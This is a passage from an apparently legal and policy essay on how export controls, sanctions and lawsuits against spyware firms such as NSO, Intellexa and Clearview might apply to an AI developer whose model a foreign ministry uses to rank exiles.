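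Even if the bill passes, no developer would need a licence until BIS used its new power to write a rule. How much that rule could cover depends on the bill's wording. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network, to an "item" under US jurisdiction. Software can be an item, so a model might qualify. The Senate version is about cloud infrastructure, which suggests that it covers rented chips more than a finished model that answers questions. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's definition is too narrow even for its main purpose.

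That purpose is to keep American computing power from China. Companies there could not buy the best chips but could rent them elsewhere. McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that the authorities suspected a data centre company in Singapore of selling this kind of access. BIS acted in November without waiting for the Senate. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows the centre will provide a large volume of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence.

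The rule gets around the old opinions by controlling the chips, not the remote user's queries, so it is a poor tool against surveillance. It does not appear to cover a data centre inside the United States, because no chip leaves the country. In a data centre abroad, a ministry could have a model rank a few thousand exiles and stay far below the threshold. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about earlier data centre projects contestable, so the rule's effect on existing contracts may be decided in court.

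### What the ministry could obtain from an American developer

If country A is the United States and country B is not under an arms embargo, the developer can generally deliver the weights for on-premises use without a licence. But the ministry also needs advanced chips to run them, and those are still on the control list. The November rule requires licences for chips going to several groups of countries, including the Gulf states. It added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because buyers there might divert the chips. Stargate UAE depended on this kind of permission.

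The chip licence can therefore partly replace the abandoned control on weights. BIS could license the sale on condition that the buyer keeps records of who uses the machines. But it cannot do this if the ministry already owns enough chips, or if B is one of the many countries in Africa and Latin America to which chips can be exported without a licence.

Hosted access from American servers normally requires no licence. If the servers are in B, the developer or its partner may need a licence for the chips, and BIS may attach conditions to it. The staffed system is harder to classify. American engineers probably need no permission to compile lists from travel records for a civilian ministry, but they may need permission from another department to break into phones.

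### The Americans who hacked for the UAE

The State Department licenses exports of weapons and of "defense services", which can include helping a foreign government with hacking. Three former members of the US military and intelligence services, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, were penalised under these rules. They had worked in the United Arab Emirates for an American contractor, which had a State Department licence to help the Emirati government. They then moved to an Emirati company for higher pay. There they managed teams that built and used "zero-click" attacks, which take over a phone without its owner tapping on anything.

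The American contractor had told its employees that they could not provide such services to the new company without a licence of their own. The three men never obtained one. In September 2021 they admitted the facts, agreed to pay $1,685,000 between them and accepted a lifetime ban on US security clearances. In return, prosecutors deferred charges of breaking export and computer-crime laws.

This case matters to engineers in staffed systems. In a lawsuit, such an engineer might claim a share of the ministry's immunity because she acted on its orders. In an export case, the prosecutor has to prove only that she provided a controlled service without a licence. Prosecutors here did not have to address whether the Emirati government had the right to spy on anyone. The case also shows that the licence requirement has little to do with the victims. The men's earlier work in the same country was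 lawful because their employer had a licence.

### Blacklists and sanctions against spyware companies

The United States has also used export law against foreign companies. Commerce put NSO on the Entity List in November 2021, saying it had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it to target "journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics, and embassy workers" (The Washington Times, 2021). The listing carries a presumption of denial, so BIS will normally refuse a licence to sell American products to NSO (Techdirt, *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist*, 2021).

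A listing cuts off a company's supplies but doesn't block its sales. NSO could still sell Pegasus with Israel's permission, but it had to do so without American equipment and software, and with a reputation that put off banks and investors. It spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?*, which suggests that the listing did enough harm for the company to want it removed.

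NSO has since tried to win over the Trump administration. In November 2025 it appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former ambassador to Israel, as its head. He called the listing political and promised to get the company off the list (Kahana, 2025, *Ex-US ambassador targets Biden blacklist in first day as NSO president*). NSO also said that American investors had bought it. It was still on the list in May 2026 (Michigan Public, 2026).

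The makers of Predator, a rival to Pegasus, faced more measures and have had some of them lifted. Commerce listed four companies linked to the Intellexa group in July 2023, saying they trafficked in tools that threaten people's privacy and security, according to HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List*. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed sanctions on the group's founder, Tal Dilian, on Sara Hamou, a specialist in offshore companies, and on five companies. These sanctions freeze the targets' American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them. In September the Treasury added five more people and a company accused of enabling tens of millions of dollars in transactions, according to ICIJ's *Notorious Predator spyware firm Intellexa hit with new US sanctions*.

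On December 30, 2025, the Treasury removed Hamou from its sanctions list, along with two of the people it had added in September 2024, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi. Its announcement gave no reason. The Hacker News' *US Treasury Lifts Sanctions on Three* (2025) cites a statement to Reuters that the removals were part of the normal administrative process. That may be true, since people on the list can petition to come off it, but the public cannot check what had changed in those fifteen months.

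The Entity List would be a much greater threat to a frontier developer than it was to NSO, because spyware needs few specialised chips. A developer in a third country that lost access to American chips and cloud services would struggle to train its next model. So if country C is the United States, it can punish a foreign developer without personal jurisdiction or a trial, but a country that makes nothing the developer needs has no equivalent power.

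The largest American export penalties were against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had shipped American technology to Iran and North Korea. It agreed to pay about $1.19 billion in 2017 and a further $1 billion in 2018. Since then, several companies have received large fines for supplying China. Seagate agreed in April 2023 to pay $300 million for selling hard drives to the telecoms company Huawei. In July 2025 Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over shipments to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC. The Cadence case shows that selling to a state customer does not protect a company from penalties. But in the Seagate, Cadence and Applied Materials cases, the government was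 concerned about China's military and technological strength, and no American company has paid a comparable amount for helping a foreign government watch its critics.

### The European rule on surveillance exports

European law deals with repression more directly. Regulation (EU) 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. It has a control list like the American one, and Article 5 adds a "catch-all" for unlisted items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems.

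An exporter needs a licence for such an item if its government has told it that the item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter learns of such an intention through its own checks, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. A company could avoid this duty by asking few questions, so member states may extend it to exporters that only have grounds for suspicion.

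If country A were Germany, a frontier model by itself would probably fall outside Article 5, because nobody designed it specially for covert surveillance. The software that turns exiles' messages into a list is more likely to be covered, because it analyses communications data without the knowledge of the people on the list. Under the European Commission's guidelines of October 2024, even facial recognition software can qualify, depending on what it was designed for. A developer might argue that it never sold a surveillance product and that the ministry gave a general model its instructions, but that argument fails for a staffed system, which serves only the ministry's purpose.

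Other gaps depend on how a developer supplies its technology. Sending software to a customer abroad to run on its own servers is an export, even if it is sent over the internet. The regulation also treats making software available electronically to people abroad as an export, but it is debatable whether that includes answering their queries on a European server. The EU-wide rule on technical help from engineers applies only to listed items destined for military uses or weapons of mass destruction, and not to those destined for repression.

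The prosecution of FinFisher's managers relied on an older control on listed hacking software. FinFisher, a Munich company, made FinSpy, the spyware in the exiles' suits against Bahrain and Ethiopia. In 2017 a copy appeared on a website aimed at Turkish opposition supporters. Rights groups and journalists filed a complaint in 2019, pointing out that Germany had required a licence for such exports since 2015 and that the government said it had granted none. The authorities searched the company's offices in 2020, and it became insolvent in 2022. In May 2023 Munich prosecutors charged four former managers with selling surveillance software outside the EU without a licence, including a deal worth about €5 million for Turkey's intelligence service.

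French prosecutors took on a much harder task, because a court could convict only if it found that foreign officials tortured people and that the company knowingly helped. Amesys sold an internet surveillance system to Muammar Gaddafi's Libya in 2007, and Nexa, a successor, later sold one to Egypt. Rights groups complained about the Libyan sale in 2011. In June 2021 investigating judges charged executives of the two companies with complicity in torture and, in the Egyptian case, also in enforced disappearances. An appeals court later annulled the charges against Nexa and its executives but left those over Libya in place.

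German prosecutors do not need to prove what happened to any Turkish dissident. That makes the charges easier to prove, but a conviction would not establish the harm. Prosecutors also could not have brought the charges if Germany had granted the licence.

### How Israeli licences permit and protect vendors

Israel grants such licences to its spyware companies. Under a 2007 law, a company needs the defence ministry's permission both to market defence products abroad and to export them. The law covers know-how and services as well as equipment, so it would probably cover an Israeli developer that sent engineers to run an intelligence system for the ministry in country B.

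NSO has often answered criticism by pointing out that the ministry approves its customers. After someone sent an Amnesty International staff member a message designed to install Pegasus, Amnesty supported a petition to revoke NSO's export licence. A Tel Aviv court dismissed the petition in July 2020, expressing confidence in how carefully the ministry reviews such licences. Israel has also helped NSO withhold evidence from a foreign court.

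Israeli officials can nevertheless limit what a customer does. The *New York Times* reported in March 2022 that Israel had stopped Ukraine from buying Pegasus and Estonia from using it on Russian phones, for fear of angering Russia. Israel could likewise protect exiles in country C, but it would need a reason to, and dissidents seldom have a powerful government asking on their behalf.

Pressure from the United States, a powerful ally, did more to restrict Israel's cyber industry than the petition in Tel Aviv. The American blacklisting gave Israel a reason to tighten its export controls. Later in November 2021, the business newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico were no longer on the list.

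### When the home state wants the sale

Licensing protects the exiles only as far as country A's government wants to protect them, and the government may prefer the sale. The *New York Times* reported in January 2022 that Israel had used Pegasus licences to win diplomatic support, including from Arab states it was improving relations with. It also reported that Israel let Saudi Arabia's licence lapse in 2020 and restored it after the crown prince telephoned the prime minister.

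The US government now promotes AI exports. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for exporting the American AI "stack", from chips and data centres to models and applications. Companies propose packages for particular countries, and the government can support the ones it chooses with loans and diplomacy. The packages must still comply with export controls. But BIS is part of Commerce, so to block one of these exports it would have to refuse a licence for a deal its own department was promoting. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes.

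Diplomacy can also override security concerns. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set new terms for selling some advanced chips to China. It limits shipments to China and Macau to half the volume the seller ships to American customers, and it requires buyers to screen remote users. In June, the administration held off adding more than 100 Chinese firms, including the AI developer DeepSeek, to the Entity List. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but the White House wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026). If the government can set aside security concerns about its main rival, a few hundred exiles have little chance of stopping a sale to a friendly state.

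The best argument for promoting exports is that refusing a sale may protect no one. The ministry could buy from a Chinese company instead, whose government is unlikely to ask about exiles, whereas an American licence can come with conditions. This argument is good for hosted access but weak for weights on an isolated computer, because nobody outside the ministry can check whether the ministry is following the conditions. For now, the United States generally requires no licence for either, so it attaches no conditions.

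Outsiders can do little about a bad decision. The Export Control Reform Act excludes BIS's licensing from the usual judicial review of American agencies. Most licence applications are also confidential, so the exiles might never learn that BIS had approved the sale. British courts are more open to challenges. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms for Saudi Arabia without assessing whether its past air strikes in Yemen had broken humanitarian law. The government reassessed the strikes, called the possible violations isolated incidents and resumed licensing. A second legal challenge failed in 2023.

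A licence may even help the developer if it is later sued over the sale. An American court might treat the suit as an attack on the government's foreign policy, as the Ninth Circuit did in the suit over the bulldozers that the US government had paid for. But a licence does not grant immunity.

### The Pall Mall code

A country's refusal to license an export achieves less if the company can move its business to a country with looser rules. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to coordinate states' policies on the commercial hacking market, which includes spyware, hacking for hire and the trade in software flaws. At a conference in Paris in April 2025, more than 20 states backed a code of practice, but Israel did not.

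The code is voluntary and not legally binding. Supporting states promise to regulate the market at home, including through export controls, and to consider human rights risks when they decide on exports. They also promise to use such tools themselves only under clear legal rules and with independent oversight, and to check their vendors' track records. The promises about buying may be the most useful, because governments are the industry's main customers and can change what they buy without passing a law.

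A state that backed the code and then licensed the sale to country B would break a political promise, but the exiles could not sue over it. The code might not apply to the sale anyway, because it concerns tools that break into devices and networks. A model that reads messages and travel records the ministry already holds falls outside it. A frontier model that the developer supplied to find and exploit flaws in exiles' phones would much more plausibly count as a commercial hacking tool.

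## Getting a case heard and an order obeyed

Even with a valid law in place and no immunity to overcome, a claimant needs a court with power over the supplier, proof, and a way to make the supplier obey. Most of the people who sued NSO in the United States over Pegasus never got a ruling on what the company did. WhatsApp won such a ruling, but only after long arguments over evidence, and it has struggled to enforce the result.

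### Which court can hear the case

An American court has personal jurisdiction over a company in the place where the company is at home, usually where it has its headquarters or was founded. The court can hear any claim against the company there. Elsewhere, the claim has to arise from something the company did in that place or aimed at it. Judge Phyllis Hamilton gives the test for deliberate wrongs in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), a ruling of the federal district court in northern California:

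1. The defendant committed an intentional act.
2. It expressly aimed the act at the state where the court sits.
3. It caused harm that it knew someone was likely to suffer there.

A court with jurisdiction can still dismiss a case under *forum non conveniens*, a rule that lets it decline a case when another country's courts are more suitable. The defendant must show that the other court is adequate and that the balance of interests favours it. Judges consider where the witnesses and documents are, what a trial would cost, and whether local jurors have any stake in the dispute. They give the claimant's choice of court the most weight when an American sues at home and the least when the claimant is foreign.

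### The El Faro journalists

Employees of El Faro, a digital newspaper in El Salvador, suffered at least 226 Pegasus infections between June 2020 and November 2021, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* (2026). The institute sued NSO in northern California in November 2022 on behalf of journalists and other staff. They wanted the court to make NSO return and delete the stolen information and name the client that had ordered the surveillance. To connect the case to California, they alleged that NSO had reached their iPhones through Apple's servers, some of them in that state.

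Judge James Donato dismissed *Dada v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024) in March 2024 under *forum non conveniens*. He called the heart of the case "entirely foreign", since Israeli software had been used to hack the phones of people working mainly in El Salvador. NSO said that Israel was an adequate alternative, and the journalists did not dispute it. Six weeks earlier, Donato had refused to send a similar suit by Apple abroad, because Apple's headquarters, witnesses and servers were in his district. He also said that Apple's suit would protect California's interest in the matter. Apple asked to withdraw its suit six months after the *Dada* dismissal.

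In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to revive the journalists' case, *Dada v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025). Three of the plaintiffs were US citizens or residents, and the majority held that Judge Donato had given their choice of court too little weight. The majority also held that NSO had to prove California was inconvenient, and that Donato had wrongly put the burden of proof on the journalists. Judge Bade, dissenting, thought the claims about Californian servers were speculative and saw no connection between either side and the district.

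That ruling dealt only with convenience, so NSO could still contest the court's power over it. On September 30, 2026, the district court dismissed the case again, this time for lack of personal jurisdiction. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports the journalists' argument that the attacks used infrastructure in California, which did not persuade the judge. The Knight Institute said it would appeal, and its case page lists the briefing as under way.

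WhatsApp had also relied on servers, and Hamilton accepted jurisdiction. She distinguished the failed suits by where the claimants were based. WhatsApp is based in her district and owned the servers that NSO used, so it suffered the harm there. The journalists suffered theirs in El Salvador, even if a message passed through another company's server on the way.

Claimants with a home in the United States have done only slightly better. The widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents murdered in 2018, said that Pegasus was on her phones while she lived in Virginia. The Fourth Circuit rejected her case in May 2025 because she had not been specific enough about where she lived during the surveillance and had not shown that NSO itself, rather than the Saudi or Emirati government, had targeted her (Berger 2026, *Litigating Commercial Spyware*).

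Loujain Alhathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, had more success in Oregon, where she sued the Emirati company DarkMatter and the three Americans who had paid export penalties over their hacking work in the UAE. Judge Karin Immergut first dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Jurisdiction in Federal Court Over Saudi Activist's Claims Against Alleged Hackers*. After Alhathloul amended her complaint, Immergut let the case proceed in *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025), because the defendants had allegedly hacked her while she was in the United States and had other links to the country.

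In the running example, the exiles live in country C and the ministry watches what they do there, so the exiles can show local harm more easily than El Faro's staff could. They would still have to show that the developer aimed at C. A developer that delivered the weights to country B can say that the ministry chose every target. If the developer hosts the model instead, it processes queries about people in C, which helps the exiles if they can prove the developer knew this. If the developer's own engineers search for exiles by name, it would find it hard to deny aiming at them.

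The exiles could avoid the problem by suing in country A, where the developer is at home. The developer would struggle to argue that its home courts are inconvenient, and the obvious alternative would be the courts of the state that is persecuting the claimants. The more likely difficulty is whether A's statutes cover harm abroad.

### Whether Israel is a real alternative

American judges have repeatedly directed Pegasus victims to Israeli courts. Berger searched Israeli court records and press reports and found four proceedings over NSO's spyware, two of them petitions against the defence ministry's export licences. Most of the files are secret. The public version of a 2018 judgment on exports to Mexico is one sentence dismissing the petition.

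The other two were suits for damages. A court stayed the one brought by Mexican journalists and put it under a gag order. Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident in Canada who was close to Khashoggi, brought the second and claimed about 600,000 shekels. A judge refused to dismiss his case in 2019, but by early 2025 it was still at the stage of exchanging documents. Israel's attorney general had intervened over what NSO could disclose. Abdulaziz's lawyer, Alaa Mahajna, told Berger that ordinary people cannot handle such lawsuits because a company can prolong them for years.

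The four proceedings weaken the assumption that a claimant sent to Israel will get a hearing there. They are too few to prove that Israeli courts cannot give a remedy, and Berger does not draw that conclusion. The next claimant should dispute the adequacy of Israel's courts, which the El Faro journalists did not do. A government that licensed the sale also has its own reasons to keep the evidence secret.

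### How WhatsApp won without the code

WhatsApp's suit returned to Judge Hamilton in January 2023, after the Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's immunity claim. WhatsApp needed Pegasus's source code to show how the spyware worked, but NSO said Israeli restrictions prevented it from handing the code over. The *Guardian* reported in July 2024 that Israeli officials had seized documents from NSO in 2020 to keep them out of the case.

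Hamilton applied the test from *Richmark* (1992), in which a Chinese company had invoked its country's secrecy laws. Among other things, a judge weighs how important and specific the evidence is against the foreign state's interest in secrecy. Hamilton decided that NSO had to show the "full functionality" of its spyware, and later confirmed that this included code. NSO made available only the code from one server, and only to Israeli citizens who viewed it in Israel. It said that WhatsApp could hire Israeli lawyers or apply to Israel for an export licence.

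In December 2024 Hamilton called this arrangement "simply impracticable" and found that NSO had repeatedly disobeyed her orders. She considered punishing NSO by ruling for WhatsApp outright but chose a milder sanction. Records showed that Pegasus code had passed through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019. NSO argued that WhatsApp's own system had picked those servers. The missing code would have shown whether that was true, so Hamilton treated the choice as NSO's, which reinforced her finding of jurisdiction.

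She also found NSO liable under federal and California computer-crime laws and for breach of contract. NSO had taken WhatsApp's app apart to learn how it worked and built a modified version that planted Pegasus on phones. It redesigned the software whenever WhatsApp blocked it.

Yuval Sasson, an Israeli lawyer whom the press has linked to NSO's defence, told Berger, without discussing any particular case, that a spyware company sued abroad faces an "impossible dilemma" because it must either break Israeli secrecy rules or lose. The hardship is real, but if secrecy excused a supplier from giving evidence, its home government could protect it from any foreign court by classifying the evidence. Hamilton's approach keeps the information secret but makes the company that profits from the secrecy bear the consequences.

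### The award and the injunction

In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, according to Judge Hamilton's order of October 17 in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025). The order cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, according to MLex's *US judge issues permanent injunction against NSO, cuts damages in spyware case* (2025). That is exactly nine times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has held that larger multiples seldom satisfy the Constitution.

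The compensation was small because it covered WhatsApp's losses, not those of the roughly 1,400 people targeted. Hamilton had kept their identities and occupations from the jury. A company that sues over its servers can therefore establish liability, but the damages will not reflect the harm to the people surveilled. WhatsApp accepted the reduced sum on October 31.

The injunction mattered more to both sides. NSO said the injunction WhatsApp requested could "force NSO out of business". Hamilton granted it because WhatsApp offers privacy to more than three billion users, and NSO was still trying to breach that privacy. NSO's head of research answered "this is our business" when WhatsApp's lawyers asked whether the company still worked on getting around WhatsApp's security.

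The order bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts, or developing or selling technology that interacts with the platform, unless WhatsApp agrees in writing. It doesn't cover Meta's other services, and Hamilton excluded NSO's "sovereign government customers". NSO welcomed that exclusion, according to CyberScoop. Binding those customers would have raised the immunity questions that WhatsApp had avoided by suing only NSO.

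The injunction still affects the customers' use despite the exclusion, because it also requires NSO to delete code that depends on WhatsApp and to disable customer access. A court in country C could likewise order an AI developer to stop serving the ministry without ordering the ministry to do anything. This would work only while the developer hosts the model.

NSO appealed in November 2025 and called the ruling "catastrophic", as Smalley (2025) reports in *NSO seeks to overturn WhatsApp case*. The appeal challenges liability, the injunction and the damages, and the parties were still filing briefs in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The press freedom group CPJ (2026) joined ten other organisations in defending the injunction.

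### Proving that NSO broke the order

On June 8, 2026, WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, saying NSO had returned to the platform. WhatsApp attributed 23 new accounts and a series of malicious links to the company. Its only evidence was a statement by Andrew Blaich, an investigator at its parent company, Meta. He said the accounts had technical and behavioural signatures that Meta associates with NSO's testing, and were connected to infrastructure that NSO controls. WhatsApp would not explain in detail how he had recognised them, because spyware companies could use that knowledge to hide.

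On October 16, Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. A finding of contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case, and she could not test Blaich's conclusions without the details. She wrote that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting those details. Rijo (2026) points out in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* that she found only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation of the injunction, not that NSO had obeyed it.

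Natalia Krapiva of the digital rights group Access Now objected that detection methods revealed in court would help NSO, foreign intelligence services and criminals. Requiring that disclosure would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry", she says in Smalley's *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (2026). The danger is real, but her conclusion goes too far. American courts often let only outside lawyers and experts see trade secrets, and WhatsApp might be able to prove a future breach that way. Hamilton has also treated the two companies consistently, ruling against NSO on a point of jurisdiction because it withheld its code and denying WhatsApp's motion because it withheld its methods.

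The same worry helped end Apple's case. Apple sued NSO in November 2021 over an attack on iPhones and waited more than two years for Donato's ruling that the case could stay in California. In September 2024 it asked to drop the suit, saying that continuing risked exposing "vital security information" and that NSO had become much weaker since 2021. Berger concludes that technology companies can act as a kind of regulator of spyware, but only while they are willing to bear the costs and risks of a trial.

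An AI developer may not face a corporate plaintiff like WhatsApp, which could sue NSO because NSO used its servers without permission. If the ministry in country B gives a model travel records it already holds, it doesn't intrude on any company's system. A social media platform might sue if the developer copied exiles' posts in breach of its terms, but otherwise the exiles would have to bring the case themselves.

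### Why Clearview's fines go unpaid

Regulators can act without a claimant, but they have trouble collecting fines. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, and France added €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not complied with its order. The Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview's chief legal officer called the Dutch decision "unenforceable", saying that the company had no place of business or customers in the EU.

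A regulator can seize assets in its own country, but Clearview keeps none in Europe, so a European regulator would need an American court to collect a fine from it. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1825 that "the Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another", and American courts still follow that rule. Most US states have statutes for enforcing foreign money judgments, but these exclude fines and other penalties. English courts take much the same approach. The reasoning is that imposing a fine is an act of government, which other states have no duty to assist.

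The rule against enforcing foreign penalties does not cover compensation. In 1892 the US Supreme Court distinguished laws that punish a wrong to the public from laws that give an injured person a remedy, and the rule applies only to the first kind. Exiles who won damages in country C could therefore ask A's courts to make the developer pay, while C's regulator could not do the same with a fine.

Even damages can be hard to collect. NSO told Donato that it had no property or employees in California, so WhatsApp may have to collect in Israel, where the law lets courts refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that would harm national security. Some countries, including Germany, refuse to enforce punitive damages, which make up nine-tenths of WhatsApp's award.

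The Austrian privacy group noyb turned to criminal law in October 2025, filing a complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. EU law lets member states add criminal penalties to the GDPR, and Austria has done so. A criminal case could put pressure on executives who want to travel to Europe, even if their company keeps its money elsewhere. The Dutch regulator had already said it was looking into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. The threat is weaker for managers who stay in the United States, since countries normally extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both countries, and running a face database is not generally a crime there.

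### Why a frontier developer has more to lose

In March 2023, Italy's data protection regulator, which had fined Clearview in 2022, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI had no office in the EU at the time, but it blocked ChatGPT in Italy, made changes the regulator wanted, and restored the service about four weeks later. The case shows why a company with a large market to protect may obey an order that Clearview could ignore, although the dispute did not involve sales to foreign governments.

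Frontier developers have since become easier to pressure. The largest have offices in Europe and Asia, where regulators can inspect documents and question staff. Their customers in country C owe them money, which a court there may be able to divert to pay a judgment. Many run their models on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and those companies have data centres and large businesses in many countries. Google, Microsoft and Meta are also publicly listed, so they must tell investors about serious legal proceedings, and a large penalty can lower their share price before anyone collects the money.

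This leverage has limits. A local subsidiary is usually a separate company in law, and in the KBR case a British investigator could not use one to demand its American parent's files. A small country may also matter less to the developer than its contract with the ministry. Country B has leverage too, especially if the developer runs a data centre there or has engineers working inside the ministry.

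### What the customer's secrecy would still hide

In the WhatsApp case, the supplier had written the missing code, so Hamilton could punish the company for withholding it. She could not have done so if only a foreign government had held the code. How much the exiles could prove about the ministry's list would likewise depend on whether the developer held the evidence or only the ministry did.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What a court in country C could do |
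|---|---|---|
| Contract, sales emails and engineers' reports | The developer | Order disclosure despite B's secrecy law, and assume facts against the developer if it refuses |
| Queries and finished lists | The developer under hosted access, if it keeps logs; the ministry in an on-premises deployment | The same for the developer's logs; very little if only the ministry has copies |
| The ministry's reasons for listing someone | The ministry | Very little, unless the reasons appear in a query or an engineer knew them |
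| What officers did with the list | The ministry and the people they questioned | Hear the exiles' testimony, but not compel the ministry's |

Even the evidence in the first two rows may be incomplete. When Hamilton ordered NSO in February 2024 to explain its spyware, she did not make it name its customers. A court might likewise let a developer black out the parts of a contract that identify the ministry. A developer that has promised not to log queries may have no query logs to hand over. A judge might penalise it for destroying records once a lawsuit was likely, but not normally for having kept none before then.

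The exiles must also find out that the list exists. Pegasus leaves traces on a phone, and researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and at Amnesty International can recognise them. Most of the lawsuits against NSO started from such findings. A model that ranks people using records on the ministry's own computers leaves no such traces on their phones.
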